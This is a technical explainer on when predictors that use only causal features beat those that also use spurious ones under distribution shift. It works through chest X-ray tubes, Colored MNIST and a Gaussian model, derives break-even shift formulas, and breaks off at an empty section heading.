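# The spurious correlation reversal condition and the size of shift at which causal predictors win

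## What are causal and spurious predictors, and what is a distribution shift?

In machine learning, a predictor can use only the causes of its target, or it can use every feature that helps in the training data. Some of those extra features may correlate with the target more weakly, or in the opposite direction, in other data. Under the spurious correlation reversal condition, the purely causal predictor does better only if these correlations reverse or weaken enough.

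A well-known case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which occurs when air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube to let the air out, so hospital archives hold many X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network for reading chest X-rays. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs came with a tube. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no tube. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 on those without. The cases without a tube matter more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually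 harmless.

The tube is nonetheless a very good clue. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, assembled 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, chosen so that about a quarter showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A tube was present in 581 of the 760 images with a pneumothorax and in 293 of the 2,302 without. About two in three images with a tube therefore showed a pneumothorax, compared with about one in twelve images without a tube. The problem persists in newer models. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that there is no reason to expect a classifier built on a large pretrained image model to ignore a feature that it can detect and that correlates with the diagnosis.

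A model that uses both the tube and the appearance of the lung has more information than a model that uses the lung alone, so it makes fewer errors on X-rays from the same hospitals. If a new hospital inserts tubes a little less often, the tube is a slightly weaker clue, and the first model probably still makes fewer errors. It makes more errors than the second in a place such as an emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment, where the patients with a fresh collapse have no tube and the few tubes in the images are there for other reasons. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of a predictor that uses spurious correlations. Whether using a spurious feature makes a model do worse on new data therefore depends on how far those data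 differ from the training data.

### Domains, features and ordinary training

A domain, which many papers call an "environment", is a source of data with its own probability distribution, such as one hospital, one state or one year. Domain generalisation is the task of training on one or more domains to predict well in a domain not seen in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the goal as good prediction on distributions that differ from those seen in training. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD).

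Write $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the target and $f$ for a predictor. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and looks for the $f$ with the lowest average loss. Its objective does not account for where a correlation comes from, so a chest tube and the edge of a lung count equally if they reduce the loss equally.

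A causal feature is a cause of the target, while an anti-causal feature is an effect of it, as a symptom is of an illness. A spurious feature helps to predict the target in training, but its relation to the target can change between domains. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious correlations as "unstable statistical associations". Such a correlation is real in the training distribution, not a fluke of a small sample, so more data from the same source would confirm it.

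Spurious features arise in more than one way. The disease leads a doctor to insert the chest tube, so the tube is a consequence of the disease. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) popularized a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network classifies the landscape and then fails on a cow at the beach. Pasture correlates with cows in these pictures because of how people collected them, not because pasture makes an animal a cow.

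The all-features predictor uses both causal and spurious features and performs best on the training distribution. The causal predictor is the best one that uses only causal features, whose relation to the target is assumed to stay the same across domains.

### A model with a cause, a target and an effect

A structural causal model makes these terms exact. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

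$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

For example, let $X_1$ be a person's exposure to a virus, $Y$ the severity of the infection and $X_2$ the person's temperature, each measured from its average. The arrows are assignments, so they work in one direction only. A worse infection raises the temperature, but cooling the patient does not cure the infection.

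In one of their training domains, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10 and $N_2$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction from exposure alone is $X_1$, with a mean squared error of 10, the variance of $N_Y$. With both features available, least squares puts a weight of 1/11 on exposure and 10/11 on temperature, and the error drops to about 0.9. Temperature gets the larger weight because it tracks severity more closely than exposure does.

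An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise. Suppose a clinic buys cheaper thermometers and the variance of $N_2$ doubles to 2. With its old weights, the two-feature predictor's error rises to about 1.7, still far below the error of 10 for the predictor based on exposure. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. If a ward gives every patient a drug that holds temperature at its average, $X_2$ no longer provides any information about $Y$, but the old predictor still gives it most of the weight, so its error rises to about 18. The causal predictor's error stays at 10 in both cases because neither change affects exposure or the way exposure leads to infection.

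### Why the relation to direct causes should survive

The idea behind the causal predictor is older than machine learning. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first formal statement of it: a model that predicts a target from its direct causes is invariant under interventions on the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical method, and their version of the argument is short. The target follows an assignment

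$$Y = g(X_{S}, \varepsilon)$$

where $X_S$ is the full set of direct causes and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. An intervention on some other variable rewrites that variable's assignment. It alters neither $g$ nor the distribution of $\varepsilon$. Once the values of the direct causes are given, the distribution of $Y$ is therefore the same as before, even if the intervention has changed how often those values occur.

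That argument does not apply to the predictor that also uses temperature. The distribution of severity given exposure and temperature depends on both the mechanism that produces the infection and the one that produces the fever, so a change in either can alter the distribution.

All this assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) defend this assumption in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature may differ considerably. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same. There is no comparable reason to expect this of the distribution of altitude given temperature.

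The argument can fail if the predictor leaves out direct causes or replaces them with causes further back. Suppose travel raises exposure and exposure raises severity. If a town starts requiring masks on trains, travel leads to less exposure than before, so the relation between travel and severity changes even though travel is an indirect cause of severity. Peters and colleagues warn about both indirect causes and incomplete sets of direct causes.

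They also rule out interventions on the target itself. A more dangerous variant of the virus would change $g$, and so change the relation that the causal predictor relies on. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) mentions a plainer case from social data, predicting who receives food stamps in different US states. The states have different eligibility rules, so two identical households can have different chances of receiving them. A model that uses only household features therefore has no stable relation to learn across states, even if those features are causal.

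Hidden common causes are a further problem, discussed below. Even when every assumption holds, the argument implies that the conditional distribution of the target given its causes stays the same across domains, but not necessarily that the size of the error does. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, note that if the noise is added to a function of the causes, as in the virus model, the squared error of the causal predictor is the same in every domain. In other models the error can vary, because some values of the causes make the target harder to predict and a new domain may contain more of them.

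According to *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), the causal coefficients are the right choice in a linear model if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily strong. But on the training distribution they can never do better than ordinary least squares, and they often do much worse. Rothenhäusler and colleagues add that real disturbances are seldom that strong, so a guarantee against arbitrarily strong ones is often unnecessary.

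### Causal does not mean stable

It is tempting to treat "causal" and "stable" as synonyms, and "non-causal" and "unstable" likewise. They come apart in both directions.

An effect of the target can also be a stable predictor across the domains at hand. Suppose the virus model has a fourth variable, the level of antibodies in the blood, which rises with the severity of the infection and does not respond to the fever drug. Across wards that differ only in their use of the drug, the relation between temperature and severity changes, but the distribution of severity given exposure and antibodies stays the same. Using only causes as predictors would discard the antibody level without making the predictions more stable. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, therefore sort predictors by whether their functional relation to the target is fixed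 or changing. They call the most useful stable set the "stable blanket". It contains the direct causes and can also contain effects of the target, but it leaves out any effect that the interventions act on, along with everything downstream of that effect.

In the chest X-ray example, "causal" image features usually means features like the visible edge of the collapsed lung, but strictly speaking that edge is an effect of the collapse, just as the tube is. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) observed in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that much of machine learning predicts causes from effects in this way. When someone writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the classifier infers the intention from the image. The lung's edge differs from the tube because anatomy and physics link the edge to the disease, while the tube's presence in the image depends on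 what doctors do and when they take the picture.

Stability is relative to a set of domains. Machlanski and colleagues write that a spurious relation is unlikely to hold in every possible environment but may well hold in the few that a study includes. For example, a feature that predicts reliably across five hospitals could fail in a sixth.

Conversely, a measured cause can look unstable when the data omit a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature and the target. Suppose older people have less exposure to the virus but fall more seriously ill, and the dataset does not record age. In every town, people with more exposure have worse infections. But towns with older populations have less exposure and more severe illness on average, so a model fitted to the pooled data could make exposure appear protective. The relation between exposure and severity also appears to shift between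 any two towns with different average ages, although the biology is identical. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, and Reddy and colleagues construct a similar example with simulated data.

A shifting confounder of this kind can leave no good set of predictors among the recorded variables. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) notes that in some causal graphs, no set of predictors has the same relation to the target in every environment. Shifting confounders also make evidence hard to interpret. If a study finds that "causal" features do badly in new domains, the theory may be wrong for that setting, the researchers may have mislabelled the features, or a confounder may be missing. Disputes over the tabular evidence are partly about which of these explanations is right.

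### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of features and target in two domains. The joint distribution splits into two factors,

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

and each can change. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same: a new hospital has older patients, but patients with the same features have the same risk. Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, so the same features now imply a different risk. The two often occur together.

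Covariate shift is the milder problem in principle, because the ideal prediction for any given $X$ is still correct. It can still do harm in practice. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues point out that a model fitted to limited data may be accurate where the training examples were dense but inaccurate on new examples that fall elsewhere.

The kind of shift depends on which features the predictor conditions on. When the ward gives patients its fever drug, the distribution of severity given exposure and temperature changes, which is concept shift for the all-features predictor. The distribution of severity given exposure alone does not change, so there is no concept shift for the causal predictor. More generally, Kühne and colleagues state that interventions can cause only covariate shift for a predictor based on all the target's direct causes, as long as the interventions leave the target's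 own mechanism unchanged.

A concept shift can arise for anti-causal features even when the mechanism that produces them has not changed. Suppose an epidemic raises everyone's exposure. Infections produce fever exactly as before, but they are now more severe on average, so a given temperature indicates a more severe infection than it used to. A predictor based on temperature alone will therefore underestimate severity, while one that also includes exposure avoids this error because exposure accounts for the change.

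Concept shift can also be hard to measure. If one domain contains only children and the other only adults, no data can show how the probability of illness at a given age differs between them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual definition of concept shift fails in such cases because it compares $P(Y \mid X)$ at values of $X$ that never occur in one of the domains.

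## How far must a spurious correlation weaken before a causal classifier wins?

In the virus model, the all-features predictor still did better than the causal one when the thermometers became noisier, but did worse when the fever drug was in use. The break-even shift, at which the two predictors do equally well, lies between a mild shift and a severe one. It is easiest to calculate for a two-class classifier, because its accuracy is the share of examples it gets right. The figures below come from direct calculation in two simple models, except where they describe published experiments.

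### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test of spurious correlation called Colored MNIST. They first give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip this label at random in a quarter of the images to get the final label, which a model has to predict. Finally, they colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours in a share of images that depends on the domain. The share is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

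The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The share of images in which the colour agrees with the label, $p$, is 0.9 and 0.8 in the training domains and 0.1 in the test domain. The label comes from the digit, so shape is the causal feature, while colour is an effect of the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domains are synthetic, so researchers know in advance which features will generalise.

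The design needs the random flips because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly and colour could add nothing. The flips prevent any rule based on shape from scoring above 75%, and colour is the better clue in both training domains.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the class its shape indicates and one for the class its colour indicates. When the two training domains are pooled in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Shape and colour indicate the same class in 67.5% of the images, and the label is that class in 94% of those cases. They conflict in the other 32.5%, where the colour is right 65% of the time. The rule with the fewest training errors therefore follows colour in every conflict. Since shape and colour otherwise give the same answer, this rule makes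 the same decisions as one that looks only at colour, even though it has access to both features.

The colour classifier's accuracy in any domain equals $p$, while the causal rule scores 75% everywhere. The causal rule therefore wins once $p$ falls below 0.75. At $p = 0.8$, it still loses by five percentage points. At $p = 0.5$, where colour predicts no better than chance, it wins by 25 points, and at the standard test value of 0.1 it wins by 65.

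For two balanced classes, the correlation between colour and label is $2p - 1$, which is 0.7 in the pooled training data, 0.5 at break-even and −0.8 in the standard test. The correlation has to drop by only 0.2 for the causal rule to break even, and the standard test lowers it by 1.5.

Real networks come close to these figures. The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored 17.1% in the test domain rather than 10%, because it relied mainly, but not entirely, on colour. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates the highest error a classifier could have if the way the digits get their colours changed arbitrarily. This error was about 95% for ordinary training and 25% for a classifier trained on greyscale images. The calculation gives 100% for a rule that uses colour alone, since $p$ could be 0.

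### How the choice of test and loss affects the result

The standard test leaves out the range in which the winner changes, around 75% agreement between colour and label. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), for example, tests its method at 90%, 80% and 10% agreement. The all-features rule wins easily at 90%, wins narrowly at 80% and loses badly at 10%. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) instead draws ten test settings at random between 0 and 1 and reports the worst result. For a rule that follows colour, the worst of ten draws averages 1/11, or about 9%, which is almost the same as its score in the standard test. Yet the colour rule is better in a quarter of all possible settings, those with $p$ above 0.75.

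*Fishr* (2021), which proposes a training method for domain generalisation, describes the ideal Colored MNIST model as one that ignores colour and so reaches 75% accuracy. That model has the best guaranteed accuracy if the colours can change in any way, but another model could do better on the test domain. Colour predicts the label there as well as it does in the first training domain, but in the opposite direction, so a model fitted to labelled test data could score 90% by using the reversed correlation.

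The break-even point also depends on the loss function. Accuracy depends only on which class a model picks, whereas squared error also depends on how confident the model is. With labels of +1 and −1, Kamath and colleagues find that the predictor with the lowest squared error in training outputs 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate +1, but only 0.31 when colour indicates +1 and shape indicates −1. Because shape still affects the output, a wrong colour adds less to the loss when the shape is right, so the break-even point is lower, at a $p$ of about 0.70. Logarithmic loss, which scores predicted probabilities, gives nearly the same value. At the standard test value of $p$, the all-features predictor is still so confident in wrong answers that its squared-error loss is 0.985 on the scale Kamath and colleagues use. Always answering zero would give a loss of 0.5, and the causal predictor's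 loss is 0.375.

In a second case from the same paper, accuracy has no break-even point. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. The all-features rule follows shape whenever the two features conflict, so it always picks the same class as the causal rule, however the colours change. The predictors do differ in squared error. In the first training domain, the all-features predictor has a loss of 0.15 and the causal one 0.18. The causal predictor has the lower loss when colour's agreement rate $p$ falls below about 0.66, and once the colours reverse, the all-features predictor's loss rises to about 0.3. Accuracy alone would show no harm from the spurious feature, even though the predicted probabilities had become much worse.

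### A model with normally distributed features

In Colored MNIST the best training rule either follows colour completely or gives it no influence on the decision. Most classifiers combine their features more gradually. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and both groups of features follow normal distributions around means that depend on the label:

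$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the mean and variance of $z_s$ can change. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and $z_c$ and $z_s$ are independent given the label.

The features $z_c$ can be called causal even though the equations are written as if the label produced them. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that the arrow could equally point from $z_c$ to the label. The log-odds of the label are a linear function of $z_c$, just as in a logistic regression where $z_c$ determines the probability of each label. We cannot distinguish the two versions using data from a single domain, and the calculation is the same for both.

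How useful each group of features is in training depends on its squared signal-to-noise ratio:

$$a = \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

If there is one causal feature and $a = 1$, for instance, the two classes have means one standard deviation above and below zero. By Bayes' rule, the best classifier on the training distribution picks the sign of the score

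$$T = \frac{\mu_c \cdot z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{\mu_s \cdot z_s}{\sigma_s^2}$$

Now suppose that the new domain multiplies the spurious mean by $r$ and leaves everything else alone. A value of 1 means no change, a value between 0 and 1 means a weaker correlation, 0 means that the correlation has gone, and a negative value means that it has reversed. For an example with label $y$, the causal term of $T$ has mean $ya$ and variance $a$. The spurious term has mean $yrb$ and variance $b$. The whole score is therefore normal with mean $y(a + rb)$ and variance $a + b$, and the classifier is right when the score has the same sign as $y$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the two accuracies are

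$$\text{all features: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + rb}{\sqrt{a+b}}\right), \qquad \text{causal: } \Phi(\sqrt{a})$$

They are equal when $a + rb = \sqrt{a(a+b)}$. Solving for $r$ gives the break-even value:

$$r^* = \frac{\sqrt{a(a+b)} - a}{b} = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{1 + b/a}}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the break-even value is 1/3. The causal classifier scores 84.1% in every domain, and the all-features classifier scores as follows:

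| Spurious mean multiplied by | All-features accuracy | Difference from causal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 97.7% | +13.6 points |
| 2/3 | 93.3% | +9.2 points |
| 1/3 (break-even) | 84.1% | 0 |
| 0 (no correlation) | 69.1% | −15.0 points |
| −1 (full reversal) | 15.9% | −68.2 points |

The all-features classifier keeps most of its lead over the causal classifier when the spurious feature loses a third of its strength, and loses that lead only when two thirds of the strength is gone.

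A spurious feature can also become less reliable because it gets noisier, as with the cheap thermometers. Suppose its mean stays the same and its noise variance grows by a factor $v$. The score then has mean $y(a+b)$ and variance $a + vb$, so the all-features accuracy is $\Phi\big((a+b)/\sqrt{a+vb}\big)$. Setting this equal to the causal accuracy gives

$$v^* = 2 + \frac{b}{a}$$

In the example, the noise variance has to grow fivefold before the causal classifier wins. If it only doubles, the all-features classifier still scores 93.5%. At ten times the original variance, the all-features classifier scores 76.4%.

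The spurious feature is still useful at the break-even point, where its mean is a third of the original value. A classifier refitted to the new domain would score 87.6% using the spurious and causal features together, compared with 84.1% using the causal features alone. The old classifier gains nothing from the spurious feature because it still gives it the weight that suited the training data. That weight is now too large, so the feature helps the classifier on some examples and misleads it on just as many others.

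### A larger advantage in training takes a larger shift to undo

The break-even formulas depend only on $b/a$, the strength of the spurious features relative to the causal ones. The table below fixes $a = 1$, so the causal classifier always scores 84.1%, and varies $b$.

| $b$ | All-features accuracy in training | Break-even $r^*$ | Break-even noise factor $v^*$ | All-features accuracy at $r = 0$ |
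|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.8% | 0.47 | 2.25 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 0.41 | 3 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.33 | 5 | 69.1% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.25 | 10 | 63.1% |

The more the spurious feature helps in training, the larger the fraction of its strength it must lose before the causal classifier wins. But once the correlation is gone, the classifier that gained the most from it does the worst, because it puts the largest share of its weight on the spurious feature, which now adds only noise to its score.

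As $b$ approaches zero, $r^*$ approaches 1/2 and $v^*$ approaches 2. So in this model, however weak the spurious feature was, the causal classifier beats the all-features classifier only if the spurious mean loses more than half its size or the noise variance more than doubles.

At the other extreme, when $b$ is much larger than $a$, the all-features classifier depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. It then breaks even with the causal classifier once that feature is about as informative as the causal ones. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule breaks even once colour is exactly as reliable as shape. If the classifier gives substantial weight to both kinds of feature, the spurious feature must be weaker than the causal ones at break-even. In the example with $b = 3$, its squared signal-to-noise ratio at that point is 1/3, compared with 1 for the causal feature.

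### The correlation does not have to reverse

In the normal model, the break-even value $r^*$ is always positive, so the causal classifier wins before the correlation reaches zero. On Colored MNIST, the classifiers also break even at a positive correlation, 0.5. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* requires non-causal correlations either to reverse or to have a "sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio". Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a more general setting.

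A short proof shows that complete loss of the correlation is enough for any loss function and any distribution of the features. Suppose that in the new domain the spurious features $z_s$ are independent of the label and the causal features taken together, and that the joint distribution of $z_c$ and $y$ is the same as in training. Let $R_c$ be the lowest risk that any predictor based on $z_c$ alone can achieve. For any predictor $f$ that uses both groups of features, independence makes it possible to hold $z_s$ fixed, average over $z_c$ and $y$, and then average over $z_s$:

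$$R^{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z_s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z_c,\,y}\big[\ell(f(z_c, z_s), y)\big]\Big] \geq R_c$$

With $z_s$ held fixed, $f$ is a function of the causal features alone, so the inner average is at least $R_c$, and therefore the outer average is too. The spurious features now act as a random choice among predictors that use only causes, which cannot do better on average than the best of those predictors. It can do equally well, as in the second case from Kamath and colleagues, where the colour never affects which class the rule picks.

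Both assumptions matter. If the way the causes determine the label has also changed, as with different food stamp rules in different states, the old causal predictor may no longer be the best one. It is also not enough for the spurious feature to be independent of the label, since it may still help predict the label when combined with the causes. In an example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, ten binary causes determine a label according to whether an odd or even number of them equal 1, and a hidden variable flips the result 20% of the time. A further feature is an almost perfect copy of the hidden variable. In one of the training domains, each cause is a fair coin toss, so the label is too, and the extra feature alone provides no information about it. Together with the causes, however, it shows when the label has flipped. A classifier that uses all of them is wrong only 4% of the time there,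 compared with 20% for one that uses only the causes. In the target domain, the extra feature becomes a coin toss unrelated to anything else. Without any correlation reversing, the first classifier's error rises to 49%, while the second's stays at 20%.

Some benchmarks nevertheless require a reversal. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images of four dog breeds in front of six kinds of background. It defines one of its challenges by a positive correlation between breed and background in training and a negative one in testing. In the easiest version of this challenge, 97% and 87% of the bulldogs in the two training domains appear in a desert. In the test data, all the bulldogs appear on dirt, the background for most of the labradors in training. By the argument above, a milder test that showed every breed equally often in front of every background would also remove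 the benefit of using the background, provided the dogs themselves looked the same as before.

The same idea helps explain why causal predictors have worst-case guarantees. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) considers every test distribution in which the target keeps its relation to a chosen set of features. Under suitable technical conditions, the best predictor based on that set has the lowest worst-case squared error. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to other losses, including ones for classification. These guarantees cover a very wide range of distributions, including ones in which the remaining features are unrelated to the target. More limited interventions may not produce such a distribution. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) identifies causal graphs for which one can construct a test distribution where the predictor based on all the stable features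 outperforms every other, but notes that this construction is not feasible in general. When it is not feasible, a predictor that uses only some of the stable features may have lower worst-case error.

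## What does the reversal condition say in general?

In the two models above, one or two numbers described how far the spurious correlation had weakened. Shifts between real datasets change many features at once, and few of those features follow normal distributions. The reversal condition describes more generally which shifts favour the causal predictor.

The reversal condition grew out of the difficulty of testing causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. Nobody observes those variables directly, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether accuracy in a new domain could serve as an indirect check. It can do so only if a model that relies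 on non-causal correlations does badly there. The test domain of Colored MNIST meets this requirement because it reverses the correlation between colour and label.

The workshop paper calls a reversal, or a sufficient drop in the signal-to-noise ratio, "one condition" that identifies suitable tests, which leaves open whether other shifts would also be suitable. Salaudeen and colleagues extended the idea in 2025. Their first abstract reported conditions under which a shift can reliably test for reliance on spurious correlations, and a later version calls these conditions "necessary and sufficient".

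Machlanski and colleagues call the workshop paper's idea the "spurious correlation reversal condition" and connect it to the size of the shift. In their simulated regression, the relation between the non-causal features and the target either stays the same or completely reverses sign. The all-features model wins when the relation stays the same and the causal model wins when it reverses, but results from these two extremes don't show where the break-even point lies between them.

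The results below come from direct calculation, not from the proofs in these papers. They concern problems with two classes.

### Well-specified splits

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the test data. To make this exact, let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution. Let $f_c$ be the most accurate classifier on $P$ that uses only the causal features $z_c$, and $f_a$ the most accurate one that also uses the spurious features $z_s$. The split is well specified if

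$$\text{acc}_Q(f_c) > \text{acc}_Q(f_a)$$

The definition compares two ideal classifiers, so it describes the pair of distributions and how the features are divided, not any particular training method. Many papers call the features $z_c$ "domain-general" because they can include stable effects of the label as well as its causes.

Three assumptions make the comparison meaningful. The causal features have the same relation to the label in $P$ and $Q$. Both groups of features carry information about the label. And the spurious features are not redundant, which means that they improve accuracy in training beyond what the causal features achieve alone:

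$$\text{acc}_P(f_a) > \text{acc}_P(f_c)$$

A well-specified split therefore changes the order of the two classifiers: $f_a$ wins on the training distribution and $f_c$ wins on the test distribution.

### Only the disagreements matter

Whenever the two classifiers pick the same class, they are both right or both wrong, and the example has no effect on the difference in accuracy. When they pick different classes, exactly one of them is right. Let $d$ be the share of test examples on which they disagree, and $q$ the share of those disagreements in which the causal classifier is right. Then

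$$\text{acc}_Q(f_c) - \text{acc}_Q(f_a) = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q - 1)$$

A split is well specified if and only if the classifiers sometimes disagree and the causal one is right in more than half of those cases. This holds for any distribution of the features, even if the causal features are not stable.

On Colored MNIST, for example, the classifiers disagree when shape and colour conflict. Colour is right in 65% of these conflicts in the pooled training data. This share falls to half when colour agrees with the label in 75% of all images, and to less than 4% in the standard test. In the normal model with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the all-features classifier is right in about 94% of disagreements in training, but only about 22% once the spurious correlation is gone.

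A well-specified split always reverses which of the two classifiers is usually right when they disagree, but it need not reverse the overall correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

In the chest X-ray example, many of the disagreements in a hospital archive may concern small, treated collapses, which are hard to see in the lung but come with a tube. In an emergency department, more of the disagreements concern fresh collapses with no tube. The tube could still be slightly more common there among patients with a collapse than among those without one, even though using it to predict a collapse now does more harm than good.

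### Why a full reversal is enough

In a full reversal, the spurious features of each class take on the distribution they had in the other class during training. For instance, all the green digits become red and all the red ones green, while the shapes and labels stay the same. If the causal and spurious features are independent within each class, the causal classifier provably wins under a full reversal.

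Let $P'$ be the reversed domain, and mix $P$ and $P'$ in equal parts. In the mixture, the spurious features have the same distribution in both classes, so they are unrelated to the label and to the causal features. The previous section showed that $f_a$ cannot beat $f_c$ in such a domain. Its accuracy in the mixture is the average of its accuracies in $P$ and $P'$, and the accuracy of $f_c$ is the same in all three, so

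$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{acc}_P(f_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{acc}_{P'}(f_a) \leq \text{acc}_P(f_c)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{acc}_P(f_c) - \text{acc}_{P'}(f_a) \geq \text{acc}_P(f_a) - \text{acc}_P(f_c)$$

The right-hand side is the all-features classifier's lead over the causal classifier in training. After a full reversal, the all-features classifier trails by at least that much, and usually by far more. In the normal example, a lead of 13.6 points becomes a deficit of 68.2.

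The same argument covers partial reversals, in which only some test examples come from the reversed domain. The all-features classifier's accuracy falls linearly as their share grows, so the break-even share is its lead in training divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit after full reversal. The break-even share can never exceed one half. In the normal example it is about 17%. On Colored MNIST, the pooled lead is 10 points and the deficit after reversal is 60, so the break-even share is one in seven.

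A test set that is not well specified as a whole can thus still contain a large group of examples on which the causal classifier would win easily. If 10% of the test examples in the normal model came from the reversed domain, the all-features classifier would score 89.5% overall, ahead of the causal classifier's 84.1%, but only 15.9% on the reversed examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse. They found such groups in several datasets and note that a dataset without harmful spurious correlations may contain none.

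### Weaker, noisier or both

In the normal model, we can calculate how far the signal-to-noise ratio has to drop for the causal classifier to win. Suppose the new domain multiplies the spurious mean by $r$ and the spurious noise variance by $v$. The causal classifier wins if and only if

$$\frac{a + rb}{\sqrt{a + vb}} < \sqrt{a}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio at which the causal classifier starts to win depends on how the mean and noise of the spurious features change. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the squared ratio starts at 3. If only the mean changes, the causal classifier wins once the squared ratio drops below 0.33. If only the noise changes, it wins below 0.6. If the mean shrinks by a third and the noise also grows, it wins below 0.5.

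At the same ratio, extra noise hurts the all-features classifier more than a smaller mean does, because the classifier multiplies that noise by the large weight it learned in training. At a ratio of 0.6, the all-features classifier ties with the causal classifier if the change came from noise, but if it came from a smaller mean, the all-features classifier scores 87.9% and still leads.

Real data usually contain several spurious features, and a shift may affect each of them differently. Suppose they are independent within each class, feature $i$ has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of $b_i$ in training, and the shift multiplies its mean by $r_i$. The all-features classifier gives the features influence in proportion to $b_i$, so the causal classifier wins when the weighted average

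$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_i b_i r_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

falls below the break-even value $r^*$ for a single spurious feature with the same total strength.

Reversing one correlation may therefore make little difference. If a feature that accounts for a sixth of the total strength reverses completely and the others stay the same, $\bar{r}$ is 2/3, and the all-features classifier in the example still scores 93.3%. With ten equally strong spurious features that together have $b = 3$, the causal classifier wins only if at least four reverse completely or at least seven lose their correlation with the label.

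### A guarantee that does not assume normal distributions

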